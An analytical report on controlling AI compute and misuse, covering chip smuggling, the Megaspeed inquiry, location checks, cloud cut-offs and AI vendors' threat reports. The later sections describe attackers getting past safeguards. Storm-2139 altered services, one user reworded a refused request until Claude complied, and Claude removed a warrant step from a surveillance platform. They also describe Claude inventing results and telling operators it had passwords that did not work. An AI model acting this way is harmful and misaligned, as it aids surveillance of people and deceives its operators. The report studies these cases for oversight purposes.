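*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contains the best-known estimate of undetected chip smuggling. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. For comparison, Nvidia said that the four largest American cloud companies bought 1.3 million chips of its leading generation that year.

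The estimates vary widely because every method multiplies or subtracts numbers that nobody knows well. One method scales up from the known cases. Suppose investigators have uncovered 25,000 smuggled chips. The total is 50,000 if they catch half of all smuggled chips, and 500,000 if they catch one in twenty. The known cases don't show which catch rate is right.

A researcher can also estimate diversion by counting the dealers who offer banned chips in China and multiplying by what each is likely to sell. Dealers exaggerate, though, and several may offer the same shipment. Published offers and journalists' interviews are much better evidence that a market exists than of how large it is.

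The last method uses trade records to count the chips a country imported, then subtracts the chips that researchers can find in its data centres. Small errors in two large numbers make a large error in the difference. If a country imported 300,000 chips, give or take 30,000, and its data centres hold 250,000, give or take 50,000, then between zero and 130,000 chips may be missing. Some of the missing chips will be in warehouses waiting for a building or a power connection.

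Estimates also depend on whether they count chips or computing power. The 400 A100s in the Tampa case had about as much computing power as 126 H100s, so the number of smuggled chips can stay the same while their total computing power grows several times over.

If the Supermicro charges are accurate, one scheme moved about as many chips in a few weeks of 2025 as the low end of the range for all of 2024. The periods differ, but the lowest figures now look implausible. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. At the server prices assumed above, that minimum equals 16,000 to 27,000 chips in a quarter, or 64,000 to 107,000 a year at the same rate.

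Smuggling seems to replace only part of what the controls keep out. The Financial Times also found dealers charging about 50% more than American buyers paid for similar servers, a premium that buyers would not pay if they could get chips as easily as before. Grunewald's later estimate of almost half of China's AI computing power is higher partly because it includes rented chips, which did not have to be smuggled.

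### Megaspeed

The distinction between smuggled and rented chips is central to the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites press reports that put deals involving Megaspeed at $12 billion.

The outline of the official inquiry into Megaspeed is undisputed. According to the joint statement by the two departments, it began in 2024, when Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November 2026,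 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

Two allegations about Megaspeed's chips remain unproven. Commerce agents suspected the company of smuggling chips into China, according to a New York Times report cited in Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to chips that stayed outside China. Smuggling would be a crime under the export rules, but selling remote access was probably lawful until the rule of November 2026. Finding every chip where it was supposed to be would rule out smuggling but would not show whether Chinese companies had used the chips remotely.

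Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had visited more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it had found. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg's later reporting undercuts these assurances. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also found that the figure Nvidia gave US officials for its hardware partners' chip sales to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low.

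If Bloomberg is right, an error of that size matters beyond this case because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell finished machines to customers like Megaspeed. Nvidia may therefore not know how many of its chips a customer owns, let alone where they are. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reports that US officials have found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence.

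Megaspeed also seems to have received chips despite the ban on sales. Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that it imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments. Server makers may have been delivering orders taken before June, or they may have continued selling. Nvidia's statements are also hard to reconcile. Its spokesman now dates the ban to June 2025, but that November the company said it had asked the government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off and had been told that it did not. The Commerce Department has since let Nvidia send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, so Megaspeed can still get repairs.

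Nvidia may have reached the right conclusion in its customer check, since it put Megaspeed on its list. But it did so a month after investigators asked for its records, about a year into their inquiry. Government monitoring seems to have identified the problem before Nvidia acted on it.

Accounts differ on why the Justice Department took the lead in the case. According to the New York Times, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce agents in August 2025 and named a senior Commerce official as having permitted the contact. That official told the agents to follow procedure strictly, but others in the department feared that the email had tainted the case, and Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. In a joint statement, the departments say that Justice took the lead after the June inspection and do not mention the emails.

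### Verifying where a chip is

Dummy servers and disputed warehouse visits have strengthened the case for using the chip itself to verify its location. Most engineers favour inferring a chip's rough position from the time it takes to respond to a message.

Suppose Megaspeed says a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A trusted server in nearby Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built into the hardware and sends it back. The signature proves that this chip answered, and the random number prevents the replay of an old answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If the answer arrives after four milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. The nearest part of China, the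 island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not in China.

Slow answers are much less informative, because a congested line, a roundabout route and the time the chip needs to sign all add delay. If the answer takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hainan, or in Johor on a poor connection. The method can therefore show that a chip is not in China, but it cannot show that somebody has moved one. It also works badly near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so ruling China out there would require an answer in less than a millisecond, and ordinary internet connections often take longer than that even within a city.

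A smuggler can also keep the chip offline so that it never answers. One unresponsive chip proves little, since a hospital or bank may isolate its machines for good reasons, but thousands from a single order would give an inspector reason to investigate. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case could not have signed anything. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection in one case that involved 2,107 servers, and signed answers would let an inspector test that many without opening any of them. This works only if the key stays secret, because anyone who copied it out of the chip could answer from somewhere else.

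Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software that estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. It starts with the Blackwell generation, whose hardware is better at proving its identity. Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use, would cover a company like Megaspeed but not every buyer, and a front company that never meant to keep its servers has no reason to run the software. The software may also not cover Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, which make up much of what the prosecuted smugglers handled.

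### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require a check of this kind for exported AI chips. According to Newsroom America, senators are considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Negotiators expected to finish the defence bill's text in December 2026.

The bill leaves much to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, an essay by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Commerce would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism could be signals from the chip or just periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move things first, and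 says nuclear inspectors come at short notice for this reason. The Supermicro case supports the objection, since the accused allegedly had time to stage the warehouse. Rehman also objects to the deadline, but this complaint is weaker because Commerce could act sooner.

Chip companies object on grounds of security, privacy and sales. Nvidia's security argument against a remote off switch is weaker here, because a chip that only signs a number and returns it gives attackers much less to exploit. The software around it can still have flaws.

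The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia and AMD belong, fears that the bill will cost its members exports. Some evidence for this came in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Other governments may have the same worry. Three companies that work on location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that dependable checks would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), citing an NBC News story, reports that the companies acknowledged they stood to profit. Their argument depends on Washington granting licences faster in return, which the passages Rehman quotes do not promise.

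Because the check confirms only a chip's rough location, as its supporters say in response to privacy concerns, it cannot detect misuse. A chip in Johor that trains a model for a Chinese military contractor returns the same signature, after the same delay, as one that reads X-rays for a Malaysian hospital. Audits, signed replies and prosecutions can help establish who has a chip and where it is, but not what it is computing.

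## Cloud providers: services cut off, lawsuits and rented chips

A cloud provider can close a customer's account remotely, while a chip maker would have to track down its hardware. But the provider needs a rule against what the customer is doing, and it has to find out that the customer has broken it. In the best-documented case of a provider cutting off part of a foreign government, the decisive information came from journalists.

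### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The unit then began moving intelligence material into Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit meant to store. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of a Guardian report, describes a system that let officers collect, replay and analyse the mobile calls of the whole population of Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers also used the stored calls to prepare air strikes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

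Microsoft investigated twice, first after press reports, including an Associated Press investigation in February 2025, and months of protest by its own staff. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and reported in May that they had found no breach. The Guardian published its own findings on 6 August with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Nine days later Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, and by 25 September it had found enough to act.

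Covington had no more access to the ministry's files than the first reviewers appear to have had. But it had a much more precise allegation, which named a type of data and the people who had collected it, and could compare this with Microsoft's business records. Smith told staff that the supporting evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

A storage bill shows how much data a customer stores and where. The Guardian's sources put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, enough for nearly 140 million hours of audio at a common quality of 128 kilobits a second, or about 2.7 million hours of high-definition video. The bill would be the same for intercepted calls as for drone footage. Microsoft therefore established that the ministry's purchases were consistent with the reported programme, but not what the files contained. It then gave the ministry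 a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. A provider that will not read a customer's data can still ask for an explanation and act if the answer is unconvincing.

The first review may also have missed the breach because local managers did not tell headquarters what they knew. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, a May 2026 report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, links the departure of the subsidiary's head to an internal inquiry into a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft put the Israeli office under its French one. Microsoft declined to comment to Globes, and its June summary does not mention the departures.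 Whatever happened in this case, a head office that cannot see a customer's data depends on local staff to describe the customer's work, and those staff have an interest in keeping the customer.

*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), attributes Microsoft's action to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not to criticism from staff. The order of events supports this, since the protests had gone on for months before the Guardian published its report, and the May review had still cleared the ministry. But the protests may have made the report harder to ignore. IHRB and Globes both report that Microsoft also feared legal trouble in Europe, where the data was stored.

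### What the cut-off achieved

Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions belonging to one unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. It still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and translation tools, and helps Israel defend its networks.

The archive had probably left the Netherlands by then. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit moved it in early August, within days of the first article and about seven weeks before Microsoft announced its decision. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud, AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions, and Microsoft's summary mentions the plan only as a press report. Public sources do not confirm where the data went.

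A provider could prevent this by freezing the account before investigating, but it would then be locking a foreign government out of its own files based on a newspaper article. The first review shows that the evidence might look thin at that stage. Microsoft chose to investigate first, which gave the customer time to move its files.

Israel also had other cloud suppliers. In 2021 it had awarded a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to Google and Amazon after a tender that Microsoft lost. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes a later investigation by the same three outlets, uses leaked Israeli finance ministry documents to describe two unusual demands in the contract. One bars the companies from cutting off Israel's access over how it uses the products, even if the use breaks their standard terms. The other sets up a covert signal to warn Israel when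 a foreign court has secretly ordered a company to hand over Israeli data. Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligation.

If the leaked terms are accurate, Microsoft was able to enforce its usage policy partly because it had failed to win the contract. Globes reports estimates that defence units have since moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as office software. The ministry's Microsoft contract is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. Microsoft lost business by enforcing its terms, and the unit lost a system built for it, but neither loss shows that the surveillance shrank.

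### The Storm-2139 lawsuit

Microsoft itself found the network it calls Storm-2139. Its annual report on digital threats dates the discovery to July 2024 (Microsoft, 2025). The network sold illicit access to AI models hosted by Microsoft and other companies, including the OpenAI models on Azure. Unlike the unauthorised resellers who open accounts to serve users in China, Storm-2139 used other people's accounts. Its members collected credentials that Azure customers had accidentally exposed online, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). They altered the services to get past the safeguards and resold access with instructions for making forbidden content. Their buyers produced thousands of abusive images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

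A know-your-customer check would not have caught any of this, because Storm-2139 used credentials stolen from genuine customers, who got the bills. Microsoft traced the images through public sources and provenance tools, which use information attached to an image to establish where it came from.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court has no practical power over a defendant in Iran, but it let Microsoft take over a website that the group depended on. Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to its own machines and gathered more evidence from it. When the court unsealed the papers in January 2025, members of the group began to blame one another. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers with tips. One email claimed that a single service run by the group had more than 3,500 users, though the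 sender had an obvious interest in making a rival look important.

Microsoft named four defendants in February 2025: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. In March it referred the case to American and British law enforcement and to Europol, the European Union's police agency. Microsoft's claims remain allegations in a civil suit.

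Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a running list of the company's actions against cybercrime, says the seizure cut off the group's income. The entry mentions no arrests and gives no measure of how far the abuse fell. The list does record arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt after Microsoft seized the websites of two phishing operations.

Microsoft has published such a measure for its campaign against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing program that criminals use to control hacked computers. After seizing websites in 2023, the company sent hosting firms more than 238,000 complaints. The average number of control servers fell by 68 percent and their average lifespan fell from 49 days to 18, but the number of servers rose again from March 2025. If Storm-2139's customers are as persistent, one seizure two years ago will have held them back only temporarily.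 That seizure also didn't address the exposed credentials, which any other group could have found.

### Chips that Chinese companies rented abroad

Microsoft says Unit 8200 and Storm-2139 both broke its terms. Most Chinese companies that rented advanced American chips in other countries before November 2026 do not seem to have broken any rules. Since October 2023 the United States had required a licence to sell such chips to a company headquartered in China, even for a data centre it owned elsewhere. A Chinese company that wanted the chips therefore had to rent them from a non-Chinese company, which could buy them lawfully in many countries and rent them to anyone, because BIS did not count the rental as an export.

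The evidence comes from procurement notices and journalists' sources, and it covers customers of very different sizes. In August 2024 Reuters reported on more than 50 Chinese tender documents from the previous year. At least 11 state-linked organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, and four of them named AWS, which they planned to use through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an AWS account that gave it access to A100 and H100 chips. That would have paid for about five weeks on one server with eight A100s at the American list price at the time, roughly $33 an hour. Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws.

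The large deals involved thousands or tens of thousands of times as much money. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers for about $100 million and installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The racks hold about 2,300 processors, nearly eight times the amount that now requires a licence. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, was using much of a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka. The whole cluster is more than 40 times the new threshold. Its operator, Datasection, is a Japanese company that had previously specialised in marketing data, and the contract was worth more than $1.2 billion. The Financial Times had also reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training models in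 South-East Asian data centres.

Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rented in total, and the suspicion that Megaspeed rented chips to them remains unproven. When investigators uncover smuggling, indictments make it public, but lawful rentals are recorded only in private contracts, and providers rarely name their customers. Tenders show only what buyers wanted. Grunewald's estimate of how much of China's AI computing power comes from smuggled and rented chips depends on assumptions about these rentals.

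BIS gave providers one warning, in May 2025, that they might need a licence if they knew that a customer headquartered in China would use the chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This duty was narrow, because a provider that does not inspect its customers' work seldom knows what a model is for. A provider could still turn Chinese customers away as a matter of policy, but a competitor could then take that lawful business.

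Press reports made the rentals public but did not have the effect they had on Microsoft, because the tenants were not breaking any provider's terms. Providers had a reason to refuse large Chinese customers only when the November 2026 rule required a licence to serve them.

### Confidentiality and the case for more monitoring

Smith said Microsoft did not open the ministry's files because it promises every customer privacy. Hospitals, law firms and Microsoft's competitors keep data on the same cloud, and few would stay if the company read their files whenever someone accused them of something. Foreign governments are even more wary. Israel had Google and Amazon build data centres on its soil partly to keep official data out of reach of foreign regulators. Also, if Microsoft could search a ministry's archive for signs of surveillance, a government could order it to search a human rights group's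 archive.

Encryption limits what inspection could achieve anyway, because a customer can encrypt its files with a key that the provider does not hold. The customer cannot do this so easily with hosted AI, because an ordinary transcription service needs audio it can process. The Decoder reports that the unit used Azure to transcribe and translate calls, and in principle a provider could check that step even if it could read nothing in storage. In the Storm-2139 case, where Microsoft owed the thieves no confidentiality, it evidently had some content, since it says it kept the prompts and images out of its court filings.

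Yet under this policy, a ban on mass surveillance works only after a leak, which makes it weakest against the states most likely to break it. The Guardian's investigation depended on people inside an intelligence agency who were willing to talk, on leaked Microsoft documents and on a press free to publish them. A security agency in a country that jails its journalists would produce fewer leaks, so its cloud provider might never learn of the surveillance.

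But a provider can learn much of what it needs to know without reading any files. Microsoft knew that its customer was a military intelligence unit. It had reportedly built the unit a "customised and segregated area" within Azure, and it was billing for enormous amounts of storage in Europe. Those facts could have prompted Microsoft to ask questions in 2022, when the Guardian says the storage began. The unit might have lied, but it would have had to do so in writing, and local staff would have had to go along with it.

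Microsoft's follow-up measures mostly take this route. It is tightening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts, reviewing what should trigger a closer look at existing ones, and giving employees an anonymous channel for concerns about how customers use its technology. It is also changing how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, as Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. Such an employee may know what a customer is doing but be legally barred from telling headquarters.

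These steps barely reduce ordinary customers' privacy, so they are easier to defend than routine inspection of content. They would probably have caught Unit 8200 earlier if anyone at Microsoft had wanted to ask. They would be much less useful against a security agency that rents ordinary servers through a contractor and sorts dissidents' posts with a small open-weight model, because nothing about the account would look unusual. Catching that agency would require inspecting its work or hearing from a source with inside knowledge.

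Competition limits both approaches. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes technology companies as "surveillance intermediaries" whose ability to cut off a state gives them new responsibilities. But a government that dislikes a provider's questions can choose another that promises not to ask them, as the leaked Nimbus terms suggest Israel did. One provider's extra checks protect the people under surveillance only if its rivals make similar checks, and no U.S. rule on cloud services requires them to.

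## Published threat reports on state-linked accounts

Unlike Microsoft in the Unit 8200 case, a model vendor can look for misuse in its customers' prompts. Since 2024, several vendors have published threat reports in which they describe how a group misused their models, say who they think was behind it and announce that they have closed the accounts.

Microsoft and OpenAI issued an early joint report in February 2024, after closing the accounts of five hacking groups tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported on how state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models. It found that Iranian groups used them most and concluded that the models made hackers faster without giving them new abilities. That November, it reported malicious programs that queried a language model while running. In the same month,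 Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese operation in which, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work.

### How a vendor builds a case

Investigations often start with a signal from the vendor's own filters or from analysts already watching a region, but some start with a tip from outsiders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers accounts closed between December 2025 and August 2026, includes nine influence operations, or covert attempts to sway public opinion. Anthropic found seven itself. It learned of a Russian operation in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group, and found a Kenyan one after OpenAI passed on a tip about people who had returned to OpenAI's service.

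Investigators then read the account's conversations and look for other accounts that share its internet connection or recurring phrases. They cannot see how a customer uses the text after copying it, so they search social media for matching posts and exchange information with the platforms and the press. All this depends on stored conversations, so a zero-retention contract would leave them little to read.

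Users often make attribution easy. Staff at three Iranian propaganda bodies, for example, got round Anthropic's block on access from Iran, then repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Other evidence includes official letterheads, the language users work in and a list of targets that only one government would care about. Anthropic gives a confidence level for many of its attributions. It has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates directed a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, medium confidence that a contractor ran a Chinese press-monitoring system for government clients, and low confidence that another contractor worked for Chinese state security. In intelligence work, these levels describe the strength of the evidence, so a low-confidence attribution may still be right.

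Closing the accounts is technically simple, but a vendor may want to map the whole operation as it closes them. In the November 2025 case, Anthropic closed accounts over ten days as it identified them. It also notified the authorities and, where it thought appropriate, the victims.

Other companies can act on what a vendor finds. After OpenAI closed accounts belonging to an Iranian operation known as STORM-2035 in 2024 and shared the details, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account was part of an Iranian network, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024). Published reports can also help vendors recognise actors they have dealt with before. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI says an Anthropic report led it to recognise an actor whose earlier operation it had closed.

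### The main cases

Most of the cases below come from Anthropic's two reports. The influence operations come from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The stolen-key case involved criminals with no known state link, but it is one of the few cases with a known duration. The impact categories run from One to Six.

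| Supplier and date | Who the users were said to be | What they did | How long before closure | What they had already achieved | Whether closure stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Spied on about 30 organisations | Ten days of closures after detection; start not given | A handful of successful intrusions | Ended use of Claude; the group had apparently handed its access to other teams |
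| Anthropic, September 2026 | Russian espionage group | Spied on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Not given | Took mail from at least eight organisations and hundreds of gigabytes of data | Not known |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Criminals using a customer's stolen key | Attacked further companies | About three weeks on the key | Broke into a French retail chain | Not known |
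| Anthropic, September 2026 | Consultant working with Mali's intelligence service | Built a national surveillance platform | Not given | Platform deployed, covering about 25 million SIM cards | No; it runs on local models |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Chinese police, state security and contractors | Profiled dissidents, religious leaders and Uyghurs | Not given | Regular briefings; ten citizens marked for "control" | Not known |
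| Anthropic, September 2026 | Two units tied to Iranian security bodies | Built surveillance tools and analysed posts | Not given | Picked out 39 opposition accounts; put tools into use | Not known |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Weapons team in northern Yemen | Wrote missile guidance software | Not given | One rocket test, apparently failed | Doubtful; the team had tools that work offline |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Two groups, probably in China | Posted against US data centres and tariffs | Not given | Almost no audience; tariff campaign rated One | Not known |
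| OpenAI, August 2026 | Operators very probably in Russia | Promoted a fake think tank | Not given; website dates from February 2025 | Channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers; low Three | Not known; ChatGPT wrote only promotional posts |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Russian operators | Spread fakes in Latin America | Not given; effects from March 2026 | Official denials and a politician's response; Five | Not known; people did most of the work |
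| OpenAI, October 2026 | Iranian operators, probably for hire | Placed articles under invented names | Not given | Almost 100 articles; Four | Some articles stayed online |

### Espionage

Anthropic noticed the Chinese campaign in mid-September 2025. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Each request looked like ordinary security testing, but the sustained volume gave the group away. By then it had broken into some of its targets' networks and had apparently passed its access to other teams, so closing its accounts did not remove it from those networks.

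Anthropic reported about 30 targets and a handful of intrusions, but not how far through its list the group had got, so we cannot tell how many intrusions the company prevented. If the group had already tried all 30, Anthropic prevented none. If it was a third of the way through, Anthropic may have saved several organisations. The count of successes also needed checking, because Claude sometimes invented results and told its operators that it had obtained passwords that did not work.

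The Russian group in the September 2026 report did more measurable damage. Anthropic's evidence agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group copied mail from a national prosecutor's office and a military college, took the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government. Microsoft's own account of one of the group's methods, published in July 2026, supports Anthropic's description of the thefts, though not its account of Claude's part in them.

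As in the Storm-2139 case, a know-your-customer check would not have stopped the criminals with the stolen key. A lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media outlets. Another criminal in Anthropic's report went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A vendor that takes ten days or three weeks to act against attackers that fast will mostly be limiting later damage.

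### Surveillance

Anthropic describes a Chinese municipal cyber police unit that used Claude to produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau also used Claude to brief its superiors on overseas dissidents, and wrote a staff manual on the method. The bureau also asked Claude for the assembly point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A police academy student got Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", a term that covers intercepting petitioners and summoning people for coercive questioning. Claude refused the student's first request but complied with a reworded one. In another of these cases, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it.

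One Chinese operator compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong, noting the leverage each target offered. Anthropic believes this work once took several teams of analysts. Another operator, who spoke no Arabic, tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude drafted the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies, but declined the most serious requests, including one for covert interrogation.

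The Iranian units shared a central case-management system that recorded people's beliefs, criminal records and social-media accounts. One unit, part of an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out the 39 accounts. Anthropic closed 16 Claude accounts. At the speed assumed earlier for one chip, a local model could sort that many tweets in under nine hours, so losing Claude may not have delayed this part of the work for long.

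Claude refused when the Iranians asked outright for profiles or propaganda, but it often helped them write surveillance software. This matters because an agency can keep a sorting program that the model wrote, whereas it would need the model for every post if the model did the sorting itself.

The clearest example is in Mali, where a consultant, probably working alone in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform that collects call records, text messages and voice traffic from all three national mobile operators. The platform can write an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and Claude removed the step that required a warrant at the consultant's request. The customer, an intelligence service, runs the model that writes the dossiers on its own machines, and Anthropic states that closing the account did not affect the deployed system. The closure may slow repairs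 and new features, because the consultant lost Claude's help.

The timing was better in a case from June 2026, when Anthropic closed an account while the project it served was still a pilot. The account was used to sort social-media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. Anthropic believes the work was for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The project's capabilities closely matched those in a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023. Anthropic found no sign that anybody had used the project's later stages against real people. Neither Israel nor Singapore is under a US arms embargo, so Anthropic's usage policy was probably the only rule that applied. Anthropic does not know whether the company continued the project with another model.

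### Weapons

The September 2026 report also includes six cases of weapons work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Governments and United Nations panels have usually had to piece together weapons programmes from wreckage and public records, so an AI supplier that can read the engineers' requests has an unusual source of evidence.

The Yemeni team used several copies of Claude as programmer, researcher and reviewer while working on a guided rocket and two kinds of longer-range missile. Within hours of a failed rocket test, the team asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests but not all. Anthropic has no evidence that the team fielded a working weapon.

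Freelance programmers in Russia designed software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets and detonate without a person's approval. They tested parts of it on real circuit boards. They claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not confirm this and concluded that they were not a state body. A Chinese researcher with links to military institutes built a program for suppressing air defences, and midway through changed its practice scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher was already running another model on an internal network alongside Claude, and so had a replacement when Anthropic closed the accounts.

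Two of the cases involve problems that chip makers also face. A Chinese user posed as an American defence manufacturer while drafting plans for a defence against torpedoes. A Moscow procurement manager used Claude to find middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong who could buy European goods for Russian customers under a false description, much as chip smugglers do.

### Influence operations and their audiences

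OpenAI and Anthropic grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020 before joining OpenAI as an investigator. An operation in Category One stays within one community on one platform. It moves up the scale as it spreads across platforms and reaches real audiences, then mainstream media, then prominent figures. Category Six is for operations that provoke a policy change or a call to violence.

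Most operations score low. Anthropic rated eight of the nine in its September report: one at One, three at Two, three at Three and one at Four. It did not rate the ninth, a group of Russian state-media staff. The one at Four was the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which had a radio station to broadcast its material. According to LAist, Nimmo told reporters in 2024 that AI helps operators write more but does not help them reach people with it in a credible way.

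OpenAI's June 2026 cases fit that pattern. The first group, probably employees of a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients, posed as Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills. The second drew cartoons of President Trump and criticised tariffs. Hardly anybody responded to either. The Russian campaign in August was far more elaborate. It was built around the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert body in Israel whose index of national sovereignty favoured Russia. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked by the institute's purported experts were copied from elsewhere. Typical posts got few views, though some linked Telegram channels had built a following.

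A low rating may mean that the vendor stepped in early, as Anthropic suggests of several of its cases, or that nobody was ever going to read the material. One of Anthropic's examples fits the second explanation better. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic says it acted before the network could build an audience. But a burst of near-identical articles dates from 11 September 2025, and the report covers only accounts closed from December on, so the network had at least eleven weeks after that to find readers. Because it found very few, closing its account probably prevented little harm.

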